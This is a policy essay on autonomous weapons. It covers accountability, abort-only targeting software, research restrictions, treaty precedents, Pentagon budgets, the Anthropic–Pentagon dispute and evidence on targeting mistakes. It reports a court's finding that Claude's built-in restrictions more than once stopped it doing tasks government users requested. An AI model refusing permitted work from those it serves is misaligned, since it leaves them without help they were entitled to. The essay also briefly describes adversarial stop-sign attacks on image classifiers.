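An autonomous weapon could hit a bus it mistook for a rocket launcher, even if the programmers tested the software properly and the commander stayed within the approved limits. Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they intended or knowingly risked, and nobody meant to hit a bus, so there may be no one to prosecute. GIGA (2026), a research institute in Hamburg, warns that accountability for such weapons is unclear because it is spread over programmers, commanders and manufacturers. The Forge, an Australian defence website, connects this with just war theory, which requires that someone can be held responsible for what happens in war. On this view, human involvement matters even if removing people would make decisions faster and more accurate.

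Several lawyers think existing or new forms of liability could close the gap. The state that used the weapon can still be responsible under international law. Commanders might answer for a weapon somewhat as they answer for subordinates, and Rebecca Crootof has proposed a law of "war torts" for harm for which no individual is criminally liable. These proposals address compensation better than blame. But the gap in blame is narrower than it first appears, because a human crew that honestly mistakes a bus for a launcher has usually not committed a war crime either.

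An approval rule could also put the blame on the wrong person. An operator with ten seconds and a blurred picture would formally have made the decision to attack the bus, even though the mistake came mostly from the classifier. Accountability is therefore a reason to require human approval only where the operator has enough time and information to judge, and where records show what the operator saw.

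Counting errors does not resolve this disagreement, just as it does not resolve the one about dignity. In the invented example of the road with 12 launchers, crews with the best support made 3 wrongful attacks and the machine made 2. Some people would still prefer the crews if someone could be held accountable for each of their wrongful attacks but nobody could be for the machine's, because they think victims are owed an explanation from a responsible person. Researchers could study whether the prospect of punishment makes armed forces more careful, but how much an explanation is worth compared with one fewer wrongful attack is a moral question.

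### A machine that can only hold fire

Supporters of human decisions can also dispute how much a rule requiring them would give up. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose "minimally-just AI", in which a person orders every attack and the software can only call it off. They argue against campaigners who they believe want to ban all artificial intelligence in weapons, but a human decision requirement would allow their design.

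People first choose a target through the normal process and send its details to the weapon. As the weapon approaches, its software looks for a short list of protected things, such as a Red Cross symbol, a signal of surrender, or the stored location of a school or hospital. If it finds one that the targeting staff did not expect, it aborts the strike. It never proposes or switches targets. Galliott and Scholz think the broad legal reasoning required of Arkin's governor is prone to error, while a short list of prohibitions needs much less interpretation. They want to prevent mistakes that already happen with ordinary weapons, such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train is crossing it.

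The benefit can be written down simply. Suppose that people order m lawful attacks and n wrongful ones. The software stops a share s of the wrongful attacks and, by mistake, a share v of the lawful ones. The result is

lawful attacks: m(1 − v)

wrongful attacks: n(1 − s)

Software that can only stop attacks cannot increase the number of wrongful ones as long as people order the same attacks as before. If the crews who destroyed 12 launchers and made 3 wrongful attacks had used software that stopped two of the wrongful attacks and one of the strikes on launchers, they would have destroyed 11 launchers and made 1 wrongful attack, compared with 12 and 2 for the machine deciding alone. These figures leave out the risk of dealing with the launcher that was spared, perhaps by more dangerous means. Commanders might also order riskier strikes if they trusted the software to catch their mistakes,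 and a bomb aborted in flight could still do harm where it lands.

Much depends on s, and the list that Galliott and Scholz propose might keep it low, because most civilians carry no symbol and neither does an ice-cream van. A broader check, such as a classifier that aborted the strike unless the vehicle looked like a launcher, would help but would also stop more lawful attacks. The safeguard is also limited because the weapon aborts only when a symbol is unexpected. If an enemy paints a false red cross on a launcher, staff who discover the trick can mark the symbol as expected, so it won't protect the launcher indefinitely. But if staff wrongly decide that a real hospital is a lawful target, its symbol will also be marked as expected and the weapon will not abort.

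An enemy might also try to fool the image recognition. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier read them all as speed-limit signs. Another team then tested a detector, which first has to find the sign in the scene, and it recognised the altered signs every time. This is thin evidence for a weapon that has to work in smoke and at long range, and Galliott and Scholz agree that more research is needed. Few other military uses of machine learning would benefit as clearly from publication as this one. Galliott and Scholz want developers to share the code and data openly, including images of the Red Cross symbol in realistic scenes, so that others can find the weaknesses and poorer countries can afford the software.

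A one-way design cannot capture every gain a machine might offer. It does nothing about a launcher that no one has been ordered to attack, although separate software could point the launcher out to people. It also cannot replace a bad choice of target with a better one. In Hua's example, the software could have stopped the supervisor's strike on target Y but could not have struck X instead. Like an approval rule, it does not help with attacks where there is no time or no link to ask a person. The gains that require delegation come mostly from those attacks and from cases where a machine would choose better targets than people do.

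### Whether the rule would protect research

Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect autonomous weapons to do damage even on the favourable assumption that these weapons will harm no more civilians than conventional war does. A government that loses few soldiers faces less political opposition to going to war, so wars may become more frequent. Once national defence depends on autonomous weapons, governments may also treat machine learning as they once treated nuclear physics, by censoring publications, restricting researchers' travel and steering university funding towards topics with military uses.

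Simmons-Edler and colleagues think that restrictions on machine learning would be as futile as earlier restrictions on research. Their evidence consists of examples and historical analogies. The United States has barred some Chinese researchers from entering the country and blacklisted several Chinese universities for contributing to weapons work. By 2021, an estimated 48 universities in China were researching uncrewed undersea vehicles. In the early Cold War the United States expelled the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen, who went on to found China's rocket programme, so the expulsion helped the country it was meant to hold back. The computing module in one autonomous drone performs about 100 trillion operations per second, far below the 4,800 trillion at which the American export controls they cite begin. They would rather governments protected military datasets and trained weapon models and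 left basic research alone.

These examples show that governments restrict researchers when a field becomes important to national security. They do not show that autonomous weapons caused the restrictions, or that a human decision requirement would prevent new ones. Image recognition and navigation would still have military value under an approval rule, so much of the incentive for secrecy would remain. The argument that war becomes politically easier when fewer soldiers are at risk also gives little support to such a rule, because remotely operated weapons keep soldiers out of danger too. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore want a significant human presence on the battlefield, which an approval rule would not provide. Their ideal is still an international ban on weapons that make a lethal decision without direct human involvement at the time of firing, although they think the time for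 a full ban is passing.

In their 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues repeat the warning about research and add a new danger, which is that civilian objects can become lawful targets if they contribute effectively to military action. It is unclear how this applies to a university laboratory or cloud computing service whose models end up in weapons. On the diversion of talent, they cite China's policy of combining civilian and military research, and proposals from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to place military AI centres in universities. They fear that security interests could then influence what university departments publish and whom they hire. Again they cite examples and earlier literature but do not measure how many researchers have moved or how much work has gone unpublished.

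In their 2025 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues also move away from simply requiring a person in the loop. They object that people often defer to flawed recommendations under time pressure, and that some drones can switch between human approval and independent attack during use. They consider "meaningful human control" too hard to measure, and make a similar complaint about the American standard of "appropriate judgement". They would apply stricter oversight to any system that depends on machine learning with known risks and helps decide or advise on lethal force, whether or not a person approves the attack. A voluntary consortium of states would maintain standards for testing such systems in unfamiliar conditions and recording their failures.

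Under this scheme, a person's approval would not exempt a system from testing, and the lack of approval would not by itself make a system illegal. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would ban only two uses outright: letting AI make nuclear launch decisions, even with human oversight, and letting it command human soldiers. To protect research, they rely mainly on universities and companies to disclose military funding and keep civilian and military work apart. Institutions could do both without a rule on who decides to attack, so the paper gives an approval rule less support than the 2024 paper did.

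Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, accept much of the 2024 analysis but add no evidence of their own about secrecy or travel. They are concerned with verification. Under a Cold War treaty, inspectors could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar permitted one by measuring neutrons, but no comparable measurement shows what an AI model will do. They want researchers to develop one, and they consider human oversight critical until states agree on which capabilities to prohibit. They cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly dismissed a computer warning of five American missiles as a false alarm. His case shows that people can doubt a machine, though a single case is not evidence of how often they do.

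A human decision requirement would be difficult to verify, because an inspector who examines a drone cannot see whether a person approved its last strike. Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which parts of military AI systems, including logs, to open to inspection. A treaty on human decisions would probably need logs that are open to inspection, hard to falsify, and free of military secrets. Designing them would give researchers a new problem, and perhaps a reason to work together across borders, but it would not by itself make the rest of military research more open.

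### Control that varies with the weapon

The case for a human decision is much stronger for an attack on a person than for a shot at an incoming missile, so a single rule for all weapons fits these arguments badly. In 2021 the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini proposed varying the required human control according to the weapon and the setting. In every case, people would have to be able to prevent failures from becoming unlawful attacks, bear responsibility for the result, and make the moral decisions about life and property.

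The strictest forms of control would apply by default, because it is uncertain how autonomous weapons will behave. States could relax them only by agreeing on an international list of exceptions for cases where people could still fill all three roles with less control. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles would be an obvious candidate for the list, but a weapon that searches a busy road for vehicles would be a poor one.

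The American bills also combine a general rule with exceptions, but Congress or the Pentagon alone would decide on the exceptions. Amoroso and Tamburrini's list of exceptions would need agreement among states that have not yet agreed whether to have a treaty, so the strict default could outlast the uncertainty that justified it. Better testing could reduce that uncertainty and strengthen the case for an exception. But a good test record would not show that a person had made the moral decision, so weapons that attack people might stay off the list however few mistakes they made.

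## The case for keeping the option open, and whether limits on use close it

A legislator can doubt that machines will ever make fewer wrongful attacks than people and still oppose a permanent human decision requirement. The argument is that nobody yet knows whether machines would do better, and a law should not permanently settle a question that research might answer. This position is easier to defend than the claim that machines already comply better, because it requires only a fair chance that machine decisions will turn out better and some confidence that armed forces will not use them if they turn out worse.

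Keeping the option open is compatible with a strict rule for now. A government could require human approval for every attack next year and still pay for tests of weapons that attack without it. Supporters of the option oppose a rule that can't be revisited or that stops the tests.

### Putting off the decision

Arkin, who proposed the ethical governor, wanted a moratorium instead of a ban. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he argued for holding back autonomous weapons until researchers could show that the weapons comply with the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. Even then, he expected them to work beside soldiers in narrow roles, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers.

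Whether a moratorium keeps the option open depends on what it suspends. In the same year, Christof Heyns, then a United Nations human rights investigator, called for national moratoria on testing and production as well as use, until states had agreed on a framework. But without tests, no one could find out whether to lift the moratorium, so it could last as long as a ban. Arkin's version suspends deployment while allowing evidence to accumulate.

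In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson and Waxman doubted that a treaty could draw a line between human and machine decisions, because automation arrives in small steps, with no obvious moment at which a person stops deciding. They preferred rules that develop just as gradually, through weapons reviews, national standards and agreement with allies about particular weapons and settings. They also wanted the United States to be less secretive about its own standards, since other states can only adopt a practice they can see. The weakness of this approach is that the first state to field these weapons has the most influence on the practice, and it may not be the state with the best test results.

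The Pentagon took a similar position in 2026. The Cipher Brief reports that Senator Joni Ernst asked at a hearing in May whether the directive on autonomous weapons was keeping pace with the department's plans. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that it "absolutely needs updating" and that the policy would change more often than in the past. His two examples were a system that hunts for sea mines in the Strait of Hormuz and a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of its launch. Both would attack munitions in places with few civilians, so the examples support exceptions like those already in most of the bills but give little support to letting a machine choose which vehicles to attack on a busy road. Tan also wants the Pentagon to update its definitions, but not to replace them.

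Officials can revise an internal directive quickly when new evidence arrives. They can revise it just as quickly after a lost battle.

### What the option is worth

An example with invented numbers shows when it pays to wait and find out. Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.3 probability that machine decisions will prove better than the best system in which a person decides. Fielding a better machine would be worth 100, in whatever unit the government uses for wrongful attacks prevented. There is a 0.7 probability that the machine will prove worse, and fielding it would then cost 100. Research that reveals which is true costs 10. The expected values are:

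field now: 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −40

never research: 0

research first, and field only a better machine: 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20

Researching first is the best choice, even though the machine will probably turn out worse, because the government can then decide not to use it and lose only 10. A permanent ban that also ended the research would give up the value of researching first, which is 20.

Suppose the government would still field a bad system with probability 0.4, because the tests missed its faults or nobody was willing to cancel it. This adds an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.4 × 100 = 28, so the value of researching first falls from 20 to −8, and not starting would have been better. If q is the probability that a bad system enters service, the value is 20 − 70q. Researching first is therefore worthwhile only if the government can reject bad systems reliably enough to keep q below about 0.29.

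If research had only a 0.1 probability of producing a better machine, its expected benefit would just equal its cost, even if officials never fielded a bad machine. Someone who thinks delegating killing is wrong in itself would put the value of a better machine well below 100, perhaps at zero.

A law on use introduces another way to lose the value, because a machine might prove better and the rule might stay in force regardless. If r is the probability that the law would let a better machine into service, the value of researching first becomes

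100(0.3r − 0.7q) − 10

If nobody will ever change the rule, r is 0 and the research yields nothing of this kind, though it might still improve decision support. If officials never fielded a bad system, research would be worth doing once r exceeded one third. A legislature that wants to keep the option therefore has to consider both whether its rule would let the research continue and whether anyone could later act on the result.

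### What earlier treaties did to research

Weapons treaties differ in how far they restrict research. The closest precedent for a limit on use is the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which is part of the same convention under which states are discussing autonomous weapons. It prohibits states from using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not from developing or producing them.

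The protocol seems to have ended interest in blinding lasers, but work on other military lasers continued. In October 1995, the month states adopted the text, the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that critics thought would blind soldiers. American troops later used "dazzlers", which temporarily overwhelm a driver's sight, at checkpoints in Iraq, and several armed forces have built lasers to shoot down drones. According to The Cipher Brief, Michael told the Senate hearing that the science of directed-energy weapons was largely done and that engineers were now making them cheaper and smaller. A state that wanted a blinding laser today would have most of the technology, although few engineers would have spent the past thirty years developing one.

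The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines goes further and bans development as well as use, though states may keep a small number of mines for research and training in detection and clearance. It covers only devices set off by a person stepping on them or coming near, so it doesn't ban munitions that a soldier detonates on command. The United States never joined the treaty, but it responded to the same concerns with Spider, a networked munition that a soldier monitors and detonates remotely. An early design included a setting that would have let victims trigger the munition, but the Army later dropped that setting. Spider is the nearest thing to a trial of how a human decision rule redirects research. The effort went into sensors and communications that bring a person back into the decision, much as one would expect under an approval rule.

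The 1972 biological and 1993 chemical weapons treaties also ban development, but because the same germs and chemicals have peaceful uses, both define the banned activity by its purpose. A laboratory may work with a nerve agent to test a gas mask, and the chemical treaty caps a state's total stock of the most dangerous substances for such purposes at one tonne. Vaccines, detectors and antidotes have all advanced under these rules. Some banned work also advanced, including a huge secret germ weapons programme that the Soviet Union ran after joining the biological treaty, which has no inspectorate to check compliance.

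| Treaty | What it prohibits | Research it allows | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use and transfer | All, including on the prohibited weapon | Dazzlers and anti-drone lasers; an American blinding-capable system cancelled |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Use, development, production, stockpiling and transfer | Detection and clearance; munitions that a person sets off | Better clearance; operator-controlled munitions |
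| Biological weapons, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling | Work with a protective or peaceful purpose | Vaccines and detectors; a secret Soviet weapons programme |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Use, development, production and stockpiling | Protective and peaceful work, within limits on quantity | Antidotes and detectors |

The drafters of these treaties wanted to get rid of the weapons, not preserve an option. A negotiator who wants to keep machine decisions available for later should copy the form of the laser protocol rather than that of the other three. But the laser case also shows how a limit on use can narrow an option that it leaves legally open, because fewer people will pay for the work if they don't expect a lawful use for it. For autonomous targeting, this would mainly affect attacks on new targets by weapons out of radio contact.

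The comparison with chemical weapons is also imperfect because autonomous targeting depends on software. A state that abandons chemical weapons dismantles factories, and rebuilding them takes years. If a drone already recognises vehicles and waits for a person's approval before attacking, a programmer may be able to remove the approval step with an update. The update would not provide evidence that the drone decides well alone. However, armed forces could collect some of that evidence without breaking a rule that requires human approval, by having the software record what it would have attacked while people made the decisions.

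### Spending under the American policy

More recently, the Pentagon has planned far more spending on autonomy, even though it has required appropriate levels of human judgment since 2012. The Cipher Brief reports that at the May hearing, Ernst contrasted the $225 million that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group received in fiscal year 2026 with the $55 billion requested for 2027. The group's job is to develop, test and field large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems quickly.

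Other accounts of the plan give slightly different totals. MeriTalk describes a request of $53.6 billion to expand drone production, and ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion as a one-time investment. These figures probably refer largely to the same money. Hegseth wants to go from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions.

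Congress has also not granted this money. The administration wanted to get it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In early December, Defense Daily reported that this effort had apparently reached a dead end. The Senate's regular defence spending bill contains far less, with an additional $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group, according to MeriTalk. Michael has said that if Congress refuses the larger sum, the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones.

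The plans show that a loose human decision requirement need not deter investment, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a stricter one. The directive lets the department field weapons that attack without individual approval, so a contractor working under it has a possible customer for autonomous targeting. A rule requiring such approval would remove that customer. Much of the money would also go to things that no rule about targeting would affect. In ExecutiveGov's breakdown of the $53.6 billion, $16.9 billion would buy uncrewed systems, many of which a person could fly or direct, $14.4 billion would go to defence against drones and $13.5 billion to logistics. "Collaborative autonomy" would receive $4.5 billion, about 8 per cent. Nobody can observe what the Pentagon would have requested without the directive, and recent wars have given it strong reasons to want drones under any policy.

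### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contractors can also limit use, and in early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled publicly over such limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

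Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and would endanger soldiers and civilians, but that such weapons might still prove critical to national defence. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the next day, gives the same reason for the limit on weapons and cites fundamental rights as the reason for the limit on surveillance.

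The objection to autonomous weapons therefore depended on how well the technology works now. The objection to surveillance depended on this only partly. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, in emails to the Pentagon summarised by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The strategy in the invented example is close to declining to use the technology for weapons now, paying for research and reconsidering later. However, Amodei's statement gives no error rates and concerns general-purpose models like Claude. A classifier trained to recognise one kind of radar could be much more reliable at that task, or could fail in other ways.

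Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote that the department did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable at a meeting on 24 February but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, according to an account that the US District Court for the Northern District of California treats as undisputed.

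Both sides said they opposed the same weapons for now, but they disputed who could change that position later. As Security Management points out, the Pentagon's limits were its own policy, which it could revise without asking anybody. Anthropic's terms would also have required the company's consent, at least for weapons that ran on Claude. Amodei maintained that this did not interfere in operations. In *A statement from Dario Amodei*, he described the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military.

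Michael did not accept that distinction. In February he called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" (Fortune, *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex*, 2026). In May, according to The Cipher Brief, he told senators that Anthropic had questioned the use of its software in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which made it look like an unreliable partner. Amodei had written that the company never objected to particular operations. Michael also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons systems.

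The last item on that list bears on research. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) likewise describes Anthropic as refusing to let its model be used for developing weapons that fire without human involvement. If that is right, the limit covered weapons research that the department might do with Claude, even though the company was offering joint research on reliability. Amodei's own wording is narrower, since it is about powering weapons. A statute could leave the same uncertainty if it banned the "use" of AI for autonomous weapons without saying whether writing a weapon's software counts.

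Hegseth announced on 27 February that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic. It noted that the limits for military users were purely contractual, so Anthropic could neither enforce them through the software nor see how the Pentagon used the model. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2-1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court found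 it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that the statute required a malicious motive.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The litigation concerns the government's power to exclude a supplier. It will not establish whether Claude can choose targets reliably, the issue on which Anthropic said it based its refusal.

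### Keeping a rule revisable

If Congress or a treaty conference sets the limit, it can also decide how the limit may change. The simplest provision is a research exemption, which lets the tests continue but does not help a better machine enter service, so it leaves r in the example unchanged. The exemption ought to exclude tests in which the machine decides on real attacks, because otherwise an army at war could call the first thousand attacks by a new drone an experiment.

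Waivers make it easier to act on both good and bad results. Experts interviewed for Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI* disagreed about the exceptions in Slotkin's bill, which would let the Secretary of Defense grant a waiver, and Gillibrand's, which would require a vote in Congress. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association called the exceptions in both bills very strict, though he conceded that a determined Pentagon would find a way around Congress. John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict preferred a vote in Congress where civilians' lives are at stake, because officials can grant themselves a waiver by making a finding and filing a report.

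MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement of the department's AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses. The officer has to consult colleagues and document the reasons, and cannot override the law. The policy doesn't govern weapons, but it shows how a broad waiver power can make a prohibition closer to a default.

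The earlier formula gives a way to compare the two routes, again with invented figures. Suppose that under a waiver a better machine would have a 0.9 probability of reaching service and a worse one a 0.3 probability. Researching first would then have a value of 27 − 21 − 10 = −4. If a vote in Congress lowered the two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.05, the value would be 18 − 3.5 − 10 = 4.5, so the slower route is better even though it keeps more good machines out of service. But if the chance of a better machine were 0.6 instead of 0.3, researching first would be worth 32 under the waiver and 24 under the vote. The case for a demanding procedure is therefore stronger when the technology looks less promising at the outset.

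Expiry dates and review clauses differ in what happens if nobody acts. The strictest clause in the Beyer bill, on verifying targets with independent evidence, would lapse after five years. If Congress were deadlocked then, the restriction would end even if no one had shown that machines decide well. Under a review clause, the parties meet to reconsider the rule, which stays in force unless they agree to change it. The biological and chemical weapons treaties both provide for review conferences. Where such meetings work by consensus, a single government can keep an outdated rule in force, so a review clause is better at preventing hasty changes than at keeping the option open.

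The chemical treaty partly avoids this problem by listing controlled substances in an annex that the parties can amend by a simpler procedure than the treaty itself. They used that procedure in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents, after an attack with one in Salisbury, England. A treaty on human decisions could likewise keep its general rule fixed and list exempt weapons in an annex that the parties update as test results come in.

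An expiry date may also be more useful on an exception than on the rule itself. According to ExecutiveGov, Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 lets officials issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. If approvals for other autonomous weapons expired after a year, anyone who wanted to keep using one would have to show that it was still performing well. In the same memo, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. That is sensible when a drone is approaching a base, but reviewers who applied it to weapons that hunt for vehicles would always have a reason to renew their approval.

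### Whether anyone would decline

The case for keeping the option open assumes that a government will still be able to refuse a bad system after paying for the research, even if a rival may be doing the same work. Critics think it will not. Michael told senators that American AI is only six to twelve months ahead of China's. With so small a lead, a report that China had fielded a weapon could push the United States to field its own before it finished testing.

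Money already spent creates a different kind of pressure. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, Hegseth ordered officials on 30 September to prepare a four-star command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The Army plans to expand its robotics career fields and to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. The Senate committee's version of the command would have its own budget line and authority over operational testing, so an organisation that exists to field autonomous weapons would help judge whether they were ready. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is shrinking its independent test office. A value of q above 0.29 is therefore easy to imagine, though none of this proves that officials would field a bad system.

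Anthropic's experience suggests that one supplier's restraint achieves little, because its customer and competitors can still keep the option open. An official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to the company only because it needed Claude immediately. But Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon shortly after Hegseth's declaration, and said it had secured the same safety terms and more. Responsible Statecraft adds that Google, Microsoft and SpaceX have also accepted "all lawful purposes".

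Defenders of the option can answer that this is a reason to pass a statute. A law binds every supplier, so none loses business to a less scrupulous one, and it gives an official who wants to refuse a weapon firmer grounds than personal judgement. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, quoted in Security Management, thinks Anthropic would probably have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Bloomberg Law links the limits in the Senate committee's draft to the dispute. If Congress has to approve each exception, the people who decide are also further from the programme and its budget than the officials who run it, which should lower q.

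The reply to the argument about rivals is that research and use are separate steps. A country that studies autonomous weapons but does not field them can still work out how to defeat a rival's weapons and judge whether they are worth copying. If the rival's weapon often hits the wrong vehicles, copying it would add wrongful attacks without necessarily winning any battles. This reply is persuasive for weapons that perform badly by every measure. It is less persuasive for a weapon that hits many enemy launchers and many civilian lorries, because a frightened government may tolerate hitting the lorries in order to destroy the launchers.

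The history of the mine treaty supports both sides. Most of its members gave up a cheap and useful weapon and kept to that decision for more than twenty years, through a long peace in Europe, while Russia, China and the United States stayed outside. Then in 2025 the members that felt most threatened, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, gave notice that they were leaving. All five border Russia. Withdrawal takes effect after six months, unless the departing state is at war by then.

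With autonomous weapons, the reversal could take much less than six months, since a software update may be enough to let a drone act without waiting for approval. A legislature worried about this could require a new review whenever the approval step is changed, and require the weapon to keep logs so that inspectors can check when someone disabled the step.

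## Whether machines, people or both together make fewer wrongful attacks

The value of keeping machine decisions as an option depends largely on how likely machines are to make fewer wrongful attacks than people with good software. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing the two on the same attacks. The evidence comes from inquiries into mistaken strikes, tests of recognition software, and experiments in which volunteers receive advice from a machine.

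### How people make mistakes

On 29 August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team thought Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker driving a white Toyota Corolla, was preparing an attack for Islamic State. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), an investigation by the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found no violation of law and attributed the strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The Air Force kept the full report secret, and the public findings do not show how much each cause contributed.

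Identification seems to have been the main problem. The Intercept (2021) reports that errors built up over the eight hours Ahmadi was under aerial surveillance. He stopped at a suspected Islamic State location, where a computer bag changed hands. Analysts found this suspicious because the bomber at Kabul airport three days earlier had used such a bag. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said told reporters that people had connected the intelligence wrongly and that the intelligence itself had probably not failed.

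Haste made this worse. The team was following several threats and vehicles at once, and Said says in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had weeks to study data the team had to digest in hours. His review also found evidence of children at the site two minutes before launch, Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*.

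Better recognition of vehicles would not have prevented this strike, because the team knew it was watching a white Corolla but was wrong about what the driver was doing. Software that could only call off an attack might have helped if it had detected the children in time.

False intelligence matters more in other cases. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners with an outdated map thought the building was a Yugoslav supply office. A machine with the same map would have hit it too. *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), a legal study that the journalist Azmat Khan co-wrote, includes this case and analyses more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018.

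These assessments are a poor guide to causes. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (2021) reports that efforts to identify root causes were rare. By the military's count, misidentification was involved in only 4 per cent of cases. At the sites the newspaper's reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries.

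The share was higher in Afghanistan, where CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, attributes about half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces to misidentification. In one case soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and in another a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. CNA also notes that friendly fire caused 17 per cent of American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003. Its later summary, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2021), draws on several thousand incidents and distinguishes two types of misidentification and three types of collateral damage.

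All these figures describe how mistakes happen, but comparing people with machines requires the number of mistakes per attack, and that number is disputed. In 2017 Khan and Anand Gopal investigated 103 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. The coalition's figures implied one in 157, a rate about 31 times lower. Some of the strikes that killed civilians may have been lawful, so neither figure is a rate of wrongful attacks.

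People can also make fewer wrongful attacks without handing the decision to a machine. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity before operations, which left soldiers with fewer judgements to make under fire. CNA's analysis suggests that this and related changes reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the mission. A machine would have to be compared with crews who work this way, rather than with the crews who mistook the girls for fighters.

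### Target recognition in unfamiliar conditions

Armed forces rarely publish tests of their recognition software, but in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental US Air Force program. Developers had trained the program to find a single missile seen from an oblique angle. When they gave it images from another sensor, which showed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported about 90 per cent confidence. If a weapon had referred only low-confidence cases to a person, that person would not have seen most of these errors.

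One of the few comparisons between machines and people involves Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition project. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. Maven's rate fell to around 30 per cent in snow. Bloomberg did not give the number of images or the rate of false alarms, and the software may have improved in the more than two years since.

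Civilian research is easier to scrutinise. WILDS, published in 2021, is a collection of tests for distribution shift. One of its models learned to classify buildings and land use from satellite images taken before 2013. In the region where it did worst, it correctly classified about 49 per cent of images from the training years, but only about 32 per cent of images from 2016 onwards. A military model would also face an enemy trying to deceive it with camouflage and decoys, although its task would be easier if it only had to find a few kinds of vehicle.

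Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how a model trained in forests might misidentify vehicles in a desert. They argue that such failures are hard to notice in peacetime, because repeated tuning for one test site can make a model worse elsewhere. The WILDS result makes this plausible, but they report no error rates for any weapon.

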